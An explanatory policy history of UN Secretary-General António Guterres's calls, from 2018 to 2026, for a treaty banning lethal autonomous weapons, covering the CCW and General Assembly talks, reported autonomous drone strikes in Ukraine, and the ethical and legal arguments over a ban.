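# António Guterres's call for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2026

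## Autonomous weapons, the Secretary-General's powers and the UN forums

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal and Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017, wants international law to ban weapons that can kill people without human control. He first said so in 2018, and in 2023 he called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. They will miss that deadline. In November 2026 they agreed only to draft an instrument by 2028, and it may or may not be legally binding. This section explains which weapons he means, what powers his office has, and how governments make rules about weapons in Geneva and New York.

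### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it, tasks that would otherwise fall to a person and that specialists call the weapon's critical functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the user therefore cannot know in advance which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

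A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, as do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. The ICRC notes that air defences like these guns usually run on simple fixed rules. Except with mines, armies have mostly limited how they use such weapons. They aim them at missiles, radars or warships, use them where there are no civilians, often fix them in place, and post an operator who can call off an attack. The harm mines did to civilians led governments to write special treaties about them. The ICRC now worries that armies are adding AI, mobility and a wider range of targets to autonomous weapons, and that the old limits may not hold as a result.

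An ordinary armed drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot flies it remotely and picks the target. Many attack drones in Ukraine work this way, over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, as Andrew Kramer of the *New York Times* describes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Some also carry "last mile" software, which steers the final approach after the pilot has chosen the target. The ICRC leaves these out of its definition too, because locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not count as selecting it.

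The Geneva talks also leave out AI software that only recommends targets, as long as a person decides whether to attack. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy cites the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, where AI helped generate targets and US forces engaged as many as 1,000 a day. At that pace, human approval can become a formality. In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would keep operators from rubber-stamping the machine's suggestions. Rickli considers the agenda of the talks "very narrow" for excluding such software, and he has a point, since armies already use it far more widely than AI weapons that pick their own targets.

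Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record two disputes from the 2025 talks over which weapons a definition should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to drop it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it and that the word could exclude systems that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that *identify* possible targets as well as selecting and engaging them, so that it would exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

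### What armies are using in 2026

Mines and defensive guns have been in service for decades, but the evidence that anyone has sent out AI weapons to find and attack targets on their own is recent and varies in quality.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. According to Kramer, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and once there it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, from categories it had learned to recognise. It hit a wall instead. In the wreckage of drones from these attacks, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer but no antennas, which suggested that no pilot was steering. The minicomputer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could see from its code what kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

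Nvidia identified the minicomputer from the newspaper's photographs, so the hardware is not in doubt. The account of what the software did rests on Ukrainian officials, who speak for one side in the war, and on the experts and forensic team who studied the debris. If they are right, the drone had little autonomy, but enough to meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it matched an object to a profile and attacked without human approval. The three victims died because it missed, not because it was targeting people.

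The evidence for an older claim is weaker. In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Nobody saw the killings. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), and the developers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, although Ukraine's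 former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that the country had tried out self-targeting AI.

The Gulf News article says such weapons were still not in widespread use by mid-November 2026, but that analysts had noted their deployment by Russia in Ukraine and in US attacks in Iran. It gives no details about their use in Iran. Even so, accounts of their use have changed quickly. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had earlier written in its *Frequently asked questions* that there were no verified reports of weapons choosing a target and attacking it without human approval.

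### What a Secretary-General can do

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can speak in public on any subject, and governments and newspapers usually take notice. He reports to the General Assembly every year and writes further reports when it asks for them, as it did on autonomous weapons in 2023. He can appoint advisers, set up panels and invite governments to meet. Article 99 also lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace.

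He is also the depositary of more than 500 treaties, including the CCW. A depositary keeps the original text, receives each state's formal notice that it is joining, and tells the other states. This clerical role gives him no say over what a treaty contains or who signs it.

Guterres has no vote and cannot make law, open treaty negotiations on his own authority or oblige a state to do anything. When he invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza in December 2023, the Security Council met within two days, but the United States vetoed the resolution that followed. His deadline for a treaty is an appeal that can embarrass governments and give campaigners a date to quote, but no state breaks a rule by ignoring it. He also has limited time to press for a treaty, since his second term ends on 31 December 2026.

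### Geneva: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that opened for signature in 1981. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes the CCW as a framework in which separate protocols apply two general rules to particular weapons. The rules come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting, and a ban on autonomous weapons could become the sixth.

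The parties meet every year, and normally every five years they hold a larger Review Conference. At these meetings they decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no party formally objects. One government can therefore stop a mandate to negotiate, a finished text or even a report. (Article 8 of the convention lets a majority call a conference on new protocols, but the parties have kept to consensus.)

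After its adoption, a protocol binds only the states that notify the depositary of their consent to it. It enters into force six months after the twentieth such notice. A government can therefore belong to the CCW, help write a protocol and stay outside it for years. The United States joined the convention in 1995 but accepted its protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009.

The need for consensus also affects the wording of the texts that states adopt. The mandate for the 2024 to 2026 talks asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Bruun and colleagues explain that this phrase left open whether the result would be legally binding. Both states that wanted a treaty and states that did not could therefore accept it.

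The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the CCW, and all three tend to resist new binding rules, according to Small Wars Journal. The advantage of consensus is that any rule they accept would cover the armies most able to build these weapons, but they may never accept one. For this reason, governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated it outside the CCW in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty.

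### New York: the General Assembly

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, where each has one vote and none has a veto. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the First Committee, which also includes every member. The committee debates and votes on them in October and November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting, and those classed as important under the Charter need two thirds.

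However, these resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states, however they vote. The Assembly can still start a treaty process. In 2016 it voted to open negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons, and a conference adopted the treaty the next year, though no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty that failed elsewhere for lack of consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference that had negotiated it, and the Assembly adopted the same treaty by vote a few days later.

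New York has other advantages for states that want a treaty. Bruun and colleagues point out that every government has a mission there, while some have none in Geneva. The Assembly can also take up matters such as police use of autonomous weapons or their spread to armed groups, which the CCW largely leaves aside because it focuses on the laws of war. But most states said at the Assembly's consultations in May 2025 that they still preferred the CCW for now.

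### How the subject reached Geneva, 2010 to 2017

The first warnings came from outside the disarmament talks. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's independent investigator on unlawful killings, sent the General Assembly a report that dealt with "lethal robotic technology" and asked for safety standards and testing. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, warned that if governments waited too long, the matter would "quite literally, be taken out of human hands". He went further than Alston, urging states to halt their own work on such weapons and proposing a high-level panel to suggest an international framework within a year.

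Brazil and France suggested a meeting of experts instead, and the CCW parties agreed to it in late 2013. They held one every year until 2016. Blanchard and Goussac suspect that the calm response had to do with a lack of public outrage, since the autonomous weapons that existed then had caused little alarm and governments thought of the rest as weapons of the future.

The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) notes broad agreement among government experts that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over the use of force. It was less clear what those adjectives required, and it still is. US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets commanders argue that the right level depends on the situation. Supporters of "meaningful human control" generally want a person more closely involved.

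In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, its members are mostly diplomats and officials who speak for their governments. Any party to the CCW may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. The group was to explore options and agree on recommendations, again by consensus, but it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. It first met in November 2017, more than four years after Heyns had asked for a framework to be proposed within a year.

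## The first calls for a ban, 2018 to 2022

Guterres had been in office for ten months when the expert group first met in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition then called itself, had urged him from the start to support a ban. He came to support one in stages during 2018, and the campaign welcomed his decision in *UN head calls for a ban* (2018).

### From concern to a ban, May to November 2018

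In May 2018 Guterres launched a general plan for disarmament, the United Nations' *Agenda for Disarmament*. He wrote that armies could already deploy weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but that there were "very real doubts" about whether anyone could use them lawfully. He advised states to be cautious about developing or buying such weapons, and offered to help them work out new measures, through "political or legally binding arrangements", to keep humans in control of the use of force. Governments could therefore choose either a declaration or a treaty. The campaign, which wanted a treaty, quoted only the words "legally binding arrangements" when it reported the offer in *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018).

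In September, Guterres told governments in his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) that the prospect of machines with "the discretion and power to take human life" was morally repugnant. He warned that such machines could set off new arms races, and that weaker oversight of weapons would make it harder to prevent escalation and uphold the law. He said he was encouraged by ten "possible guiding principles" that the Geneva experts had agreed on a month earlier, and he called for more work, but he did not ask for a ban.

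Guterres first called for international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons on 5 November 2018, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. In the speech, which the UN published as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*, he said these weapons would make it harder to avoid escalation and to guarantee respect for humanitarian law and human rights.

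A minute later he told the same audience that treaties are usually too slow for technology. By the time governments have discussed, approved, ratified and implemented a convention, he said, "everything is already very different". For most technologies he preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and researchers could agree on together. He acknowledged that some areas need international law, and presumably counted weapons among them, but he did not explain how a weapons treaty would avoid this delay.

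Six days later, in his Paris Peace Forum speech, *World Leaders ‘Cannot Be Sleepwalkers’ about Climate Change, Rising Nationalism* (2018), he called on states directly to ban the weapons. He said that less stringent rules would be enough "in other areas", as long as someone monitored the commitments rigorously. He also described the weapons more narrowly than in Lisbon, where he had talked about machines that select and destroy targets. In Paris he asked his listeners to imagine a system that could "target and attack human beings" by itself. A ban on such systems would not cover the guns that protect ships from missiles.

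### The guiding principles and the message of March 2019

In March 2019 Michael Møller, who ran the UN's Geneva office, read the experts a message from Guterres, published as *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*. In it, Guterres repeated his call for a legal prohibition. He also noted that some governments wanted new law while others preferred political measures and guidelines, and told the experts that their task was to "narrow these differences". The two passages are somewhat at odds, because guidelines cannot legally prohibit anything. He was probably being tactful, since the group decides by consensus and he has no vote in it.

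He also praised the guiding principles for drawing "an important line in the sand". The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists all ten. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and armies must operate them within a responsible chain of command. States should check whether a new weapon would be lawful, assess its risks, and protect it from hackers and terrorists. They should also consider how the technology might help armies obey the law, avoid hampering its peaceful uses, and not describe it in human terms. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate place for the talks.

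In 2019 the experts dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, and the CCW's parties adopted the list that November. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the eleventh principle was the only addition in a year. It also noted that France and Germany had begun to present the list as a political declaration, which they had proposed in 2018 instead of a treaty.

The added paragraph says that "human–machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. It does not require a person to approve an attack. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the United States also had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the experts' 2019 report,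 because it preferred "human judgement". The limit Guterres described was therefore weaker than he suggested. A commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that chooses whom to attack, and a state can accept all eleven principles while building such a weapon.

### A ban in September 2021, restrictions in December

Guterres raised the subject again in the General Assembly on 21 September 2021. Speaking in French, he said that autonomous weapons could now target and kill people without human intervention and should be banned, according to the text in *Discorso del Segretario Generale all’Assemblea Generale*, published by the UN information centre UNRIC. In the English version circulated by the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will (2021), he added that there was "no consensus on how to regulate those technologies".

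In his 2018 speeches, Guterres mostly described lethal autonomous weapons as a future possibility. In March 2021, a UN panel reported on a Turkish-made drone used in Libya. The Washington Times (2021) quoted the panel's finding that the drone's operators could program it to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to them. This finding about the drone's capabilities does not establish whether it chose a target by itself in Libya, or whether anyone died as a result.

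JURIST's *UN chief calls for action against autonomous weapons* (2021) reports that Guterres urged delegates to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which opened on 13 December 2021, to agree on an ambitious plan to establish "restrictions on the use of certain types of autonomous weapons". This was less than the ban he had wanted in September, because it would limit only how armies use the weapons, and only for some types. He may have been adapting his words to the meeting, since the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", though he left out "prohibitions".

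The milder request did not help. According to a story carried by Gadgets 360, a diplomat at the talks told reporters that a treaty had too little support but that states might agree on principles to apply at home. The conference ended on 17 December without an agreement to start negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that it had produced nothing of substance. Russia and the United States had rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

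### The argument for a ban

Guterres never set out his case in full. His statements from these years suggest an argument like this:

1. Machines can, or soon will, select people and kill them without human involvement.
2. Such killing is wrong in itself, or leaves nobody accountable, or leads to unlawful deaths and faster escalation.
3. Existing law and voluntary rules are not enough to prevent it.
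4. Therefore international law should ban these machines.

Few people now dispute that lethal autonomous weapons are possible. Governments that oppose a treaty mostly argue that existing law is enough. But the case for a ban also depends on what exactly is bad about these weapons. Guterres combined several objections that need to be considered separately, because better machines would overcome only some of them.

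### Whether such killing is wrong in itself

In a report for the August 2018 talks, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause. Under this old provision of the laws of war, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people even when no specific treaty does. Guterres may have had the clause in mind when he chose the word "repugnant", since his disarmament agenda mentions weapons "repugnant to public conscience".

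The moral idea behind this is that killing a person is a grave act, and someone who can understand its gravity should make the decision. A sensor that matches a heat signature to a profile cannot understand that, see a reason to spare a particular person, or relent. The Austrian ambassador Thomas Hajnoczi told the *New York Times* in 2018 that a machine has no "measure of moral judgment or mercy", as the campaign reported.

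Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that a human does decide, by switching the weapon on, and that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider each victim either. They add that an army has obligations to its own soldiers, so it needs a good reason to send a person to do a dangerous job that a machine can do. Using the machine, they argue, also spares that person the memory of having killed.

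Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots away from the target, which weakens the argument that autonomy protects soldiers from danger. Autonomy adds protection only where jamming cuts the radio link or pilots have to work close to the front, though both are common in Ukraine. Relieving soldiers of the moral burden of deciding to kill also removes a restraint, because soldiers who dread killing sometimes hold their fire.

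The hardest case for this view is a machine that reliably kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. Anyone who thinks machine killing is wrong in itself must still reject it, and so accept that more civilians will die so that a human makes the decision to kill. The position is consistent, but the civilians concerned might not agree with it, and Guterres did not say in these speeches whether he would accept those additional deaths. Better technology cannot remove the objection, because it does not depend on how well the machine performs. The objection is therefore the best basis for a permanent ban, though only on weapons that target people, as in his Paris speech.

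### Whether anyone is accountable

In 2019, Brazil warned the experts that autonomous weapons could dilute the idea of accountability, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report. If an autonomous drone mistook a bus for an army truck, the drone could not stand trial, the commander would not have chosen the bus, and the programmers would not have known about it.

The United States replies that existing law already requires clear accountability from human commanders (summarised in Breaking Defense, 2023), and the guiding principles include the same commitment. This works in flagrant cases, such as when a commander breaks the law by launching a weapon into a crowded town with no idea what it will hit.

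A careful commander who tested the weapon and had no reason to expect a bus to match the profile has probably committed no war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The rule that holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes does not apply, because a drone cannot commit a crime. This leaves no individual responsible for the deaths, though the state that sent the drone may still owe reparations.

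The same is true when a human pilot makes an honest mistake, which courts rarely punish, so autonomous weapons did not create this gap. They could widen it, though. The ICRC points out that users do not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, so more people can truthfully say they did not foresee the result. Engineers could narrow the gap by building more predictable weapons that record what triggered each attack. Governments could narrow it further by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly, or by limiting where and for how long one may operate. The accountability problem is a good reason for strict rules, but it supports a complete ban only if those rules would fail.

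### Whether they would break the laws of war

Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might do this better than people, because a robot does not fear for its life, so it can wait to be sure before shooting, and does not take revenge for dead friends. He cites a 2006 Army survey in which about a tenth of American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging property. Arkin also favours a moratorium until robots can meet the standard. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Russia and the United States argued in the 2019 talks that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law by allowing more precise force.

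Guterres had partly conceded this in the disarmament agenda, accepting that technology might make some weapons more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders. But he distinguished accuracy from judgment. A machine may hit its target and still fail to recognize that a man with a rifle is surrendering, or that a bridge is not worth the lives of the people on it. He wrote that machines were then "far from the point" of making such decisions reliably.

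That was a judgment about the technology of 2018, and AI has improved greatly since. A small computer on a drone is still much less capable than the best models in a data centre, and it faces an enemy who tries to deceive it. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall instead of its target. Even so, this part of the case weakens as the technology improves. A more durable reply to Arkin is that the frightened soldier is the wrong comparison. A remote pilot is not in a firefight either, and an army can give that pilot the same sensors and software while still requiring a human decision before each attack. Arkin's argument then favours full autonomy only where the communications link fails or a person would be too slow.

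Speed also creates a risk of escalation. If two armies' machines react to each other in seconds, a malfunction could start an exchange of fire before anyone understands what happened. Improving the software does not remove this risk, and making it faster adds to it. But the same speed makes the weapons hard to give up. In December 2021, David van Weel of NATO argued that people cannot stop a swarm of attacking drones without AI, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A rule could ban attacks on people but exempt defences against incoming weapons.

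In the agenda, Guterres also warned that the appearance of "casualty-free warfare" would make governments more willing to use force. The ICRC repeated the worry in 2023. This is a reply to the claim that robots spare soldiers, because a government can more easily start a war in which it loses no soldiers. But the same argument applies to missiles and piloted drones, and Guterres mentioned "remote operation" alongside autonomy. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the retired US general David Deptula, who argues against a ban, likens the calls for one to earlier calls for restrictions on drones.

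### Whether any state wanted such weapons

In the March 2019 message, Guterres also wrote that he knew of "no State or armed force" that wanted fully autonomous weapons that could kill people. UN News' *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN chief* (2019) went further, stating that no country was in favour of them.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all rejected negotiations on new law at the talks a year earlier. Governments gave reasons other than wanting the weapons. Russia called the subject "extremely premature and speculative" in the General Assembly that autumn, and Finland, which was not among the five, thought it wrong to ban weapons whose characteristics nobody had agreed on. China had called for a ban only on using the weapons, which would leave states free to develop and produce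 them. Under the very narrow definition in its position paper, a weapon counted only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could go on learning by itself.

The remark was literally true, since no government had declared itself in favour of such weapons. But Guterres went too far in presenting it as evidence of "the prevailing sentiment across the world". Russia and the United States had argued that autonomous weapons might make war more lawful, which is a reason to want them. When the Assembly later asked governments for their views, his own report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), had to cover "potential benefits" as well as concerns.

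What the treaty would ban depends on what Guterres meant by "power and discretion". Discretion normally means freedom to decide. No state admits to wanting a weapon that decides for itself whom to kill, so governments would give up nothing by banning one, and every existing weapon would stay in service. "Discretion" is also an odd word for a device that compares sensor readings with a profile. In the speech in which he first used the word before the Assembly, he welcomed a set of principles under which governments should not describe these weapons in human terms.

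On the day Guterres first called for a ban, the Reuters journalist Axel Bugge reported an interview with him in Lisbon. Guterres used a plainer word there, "capacity", when describing machines that could take lives "on their own without human control". Some states do want weapons close to that description. Israel has for decades sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and destroys radars by itself, though it targets equipment, not people. US policy also permits autonomous weapons if they meet its flexible test of "appropriate" human judgment. Guterres's claim that nobody wanted these weapons therefore holds only if "discretion" means real choice, but a ban would be worth having only if it covered machines that merely match targets to a profile. By July 2026 he had dropped the word "discretion", and Common Dreams quoted him condemning machines that select and engage a target "without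 human control and judgment".

Governments came closest to a shared position in October 2022, when the United States joined 69 other states in a statement to the First Committee. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* quotes the statement's call for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" when they use weapons. The drafters included both "control", the campaigners' term, and "judgment", the American one, and left each government to decide what was appropriate.

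## A treaty by 2026: the deadline, the Red Cross appeal and the Assembly votes, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper he wrote to prepare for a September 2024 summit of world leaders. In it he set a 2026 deadline for the ban he had wanted since 2018 and outlined what a treaty should contain.

### What he asked for

Stop Killer Robots' *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law* reports that Guterres asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used" in line with international humanitarian law, and "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

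In the same paper he repeated that it is morally repugnant for machines to have "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement", so international law should prohibit them. The ban he requested would cover only some of these machines. For example, an army might be able to lawfully use a drone that hunted soldiers across an empty desert without human involvement, in which case governments would only have to regulate it.

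How many fewer weapons governments would ban depends on how they read the word "and". If a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban would cover only weapons that operate without human control and cannot be used lawfully. Existing law already forbids using a weapon that cannot comply with it, as several states pointed out in the United Nations report of 2024. The ban would then add little, except perhaps to stop states from developing or selling such weapons. If "and" instead joins two separate groups, governments would ban every weapon without human control as well as every unlawful one, a much broader ban.

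The first reading is the more natural one. The 2024 report's summary of what many states wanted lists weapons completely outside human control "and those that could not be operated" lawfully, and the word "those" makes clear that there are two groups. Guterres's own request in the same report does not include that word, so he left the ambiguity in place a year later.

The words "control or oversight" also affect which weapons the ban would cover. A weapon that selected its own target would escape the ban if a soldier was watching on a screen and could stop the attack, because that counts as oversight. A treaty would have to settle how closely the soldier must watch.

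### The appeal with the Red Cross

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to world leaders to start treaty negotiations and finish them by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning, which it describes as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself".

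The description is misleading. Engineers usually train a recognition program before it is used and don't change it afterwards, so it does not rewrite itself in flight. It can still be unpredictable, because nobody can test it on everything it might see in a war. But some trained programs are much more reliable than others, and a ban on all of them would cover nearly every modern weapon that recognises its targets with a camera. Negotiators would do better to ban weapons that exceed a certain level of unpredictability than to ban every weapon that uses a trained program.

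For all other autonomous weapons, the two leaders proposed limits on the types of target, on where, when and for how long armies use them, and on the scale of force. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. These proposals spell out what "regulate" might mean, which Guterres had left open in July.

They also called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". But when they explained what prohibition means in practice, they named unpredictable weapons and did not separately name weapons that target people. In 2021 the ICRC had proposed that governments ban both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against people. It proposed restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and mostly to places without civilians. The ICRC says its aim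 "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

Perhaps Guterres and Spoljaric hoped to keep the support of more governments. In the 2024 report, "many" states support the two-tier approach in general, but only "several" want to ban weapons that target humans directly.

### Two weapons under the three texts

Two weapons illustrate the differences: a radar-hunting munition like Israel's Harpy, and a small drone with software trained to pick out people carrying rifles. A soldier launches each into a chosen area. After that, nobody approves the attack or can call it off.

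| | Munition that homes on radars | Drone that picks out people |
|---|---|---|
| New Agenda for Peace | Restrict, if a weapon must meet both conditions; unclear, if lack of control is enough | Unclear, if it must meet both conditions; probably ban, if lack of control is enough |
| Joint appeal | Restrict its targets, area, time and force, and add a way to stop it | Ban, though the grounds are partly unclear |
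| ICRC proposal | Restrict in a similar way, and mostly keep it away from civilians | Ban, however accurate it is |

The New Agenda leaves unclear whether the proposed ban would cover a munition if a soldier chooses when and where to launch it. A government could argue that this choice gives the soldier control. If it does not, and lack of control is enough for a ban, then Guterres asked states to outlaw a weapon that armies have owned for decades.

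The drone's maker could say that an army can use it lawfully in a trench line with no civilians for miles around. Critics would answer that even there it must spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, which a program that looks for rifles may not do. But if "cannot be used" lawfully covers only weapons that have no lawful use in any circumstances, very few would be banned, and the drone might be legal under a treaty that Guterres proposed in order to outlaw such machines.

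The joint appeal would ban the drone because it relies on machine learning. If its maker replaced the camera software with a simple heat sensor, the case for a ban would depend instead on the appeal's general language about machines that take lives. The ICRC's rule is the clearest of the three because it applies in the same way whatever the software. But it is not fully consistent. A drone that attacks trucks kills the drivers, yet it could remain legal under the ICRC's scheme because its target is the truck.

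### The experts' timetable

In November 2023 the parties to the CCW asked their expert group to agree on elements of an instrument by the Review Conference in 2026, and "preferably before the end of 2025". Stop Killer Robots later quoted that preference to them.

This timetable hardly fitted the Secretary-General's. If the group used all its time, it would deliver only the elements of a treaty in the year when he wanted the treaty finished. Even if the experts agreed on those elements, the parties would still have to decide, again by consensus, to negotiate a treaty. In August 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that states needed to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the deadline. That could have worked, since governments had needed only about a year to negotiate the landmine ban, but it would have meant going ahead without the states that preferred Geneva.

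### Three resolutions in New York

Austria and its partners took the subject to the General Assembly instead, and the Assembly adopted a resolution on it in each of three years. United Nations voting records and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* give the results of the final votes:

| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
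|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In the first resolution, the Assembly asked Guterres to collect the views of governments and others and report on them within a year. It stressed the "urgent need" to deal with the problem of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the experts in Geneva. The resolution mentions neither a treaty nor 2026, and only recognises the Secretary-General's "efforts" in the New Agenda for Peace.

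Guterres published the report in August 2024. It covers the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, according to Klare and Liang's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024). Klare and Liang cite a count by Stop Killer Robots in which 47 states supported some form of prohibition or regulation, while China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed to a treaty or undecided.

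In his conclusions Guterres found "widespread recognition that human control is essential", but his summary of the replies includes the view that a focus on meaningful human control "was not useful", and several states thought existing law was sufficient. He repeated the two-tier request and the 2026 deadline. This time he put the sentence about targeting humans in the same paragraph, but did not say whether it should become a rule of the treaty. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil their mandate quickly and also encouraged the Assembly to keep discussing the subject.

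Guterres hoped the Summit of the Future in September 2024 would build momentum for the deadline. World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future there, but it was weaker than his request. They promised to advance the expert group's talks "with urgency" and to aim for an instrument, again without deciding whether it would be binding, and they set no date for a treaty.

The second resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The consultations were the first UN talks on these weapons open to every member state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

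More states abstained in 2024 than in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had all voted for the first resolution but abstained on the second. All six are close to Russia or at war with it, and they may have wanted to keep these weapons for their own defence, though their votes alone cannot prove it. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025. India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second and voted for the third.

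Guterres sent the May consultations a video message, which the UN published as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. He again called for a binding instrument by 2026 but did not mention the two tiers. He ended by looking forward to a world in which lethal autonomous weapons "have no place", which sounds like a ban on all of them. He also told the delegates that their work and that of others around the world, including under the CCW, was "moving us in the right direction".

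The General Assembly's third resolution, of December 2025, notes Guterres's remark that work under the CCW "is moving in the right direction" but leaves out the work elsewhere. It also notes his calls for treaty negotiations without endorsing them. Its main paragraph calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", without specifying when those negotiations should begin or whether they should produce a treaty.

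The Assembly also encouraged "further exchanges" between states but scheduled no more consultations of its own. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this a "modest approach" and expressed disappointment that states had not launched negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states had told the expert group they were ready to negotiate based on its "rolling text", the draft that the group's chair revises as talks continue.

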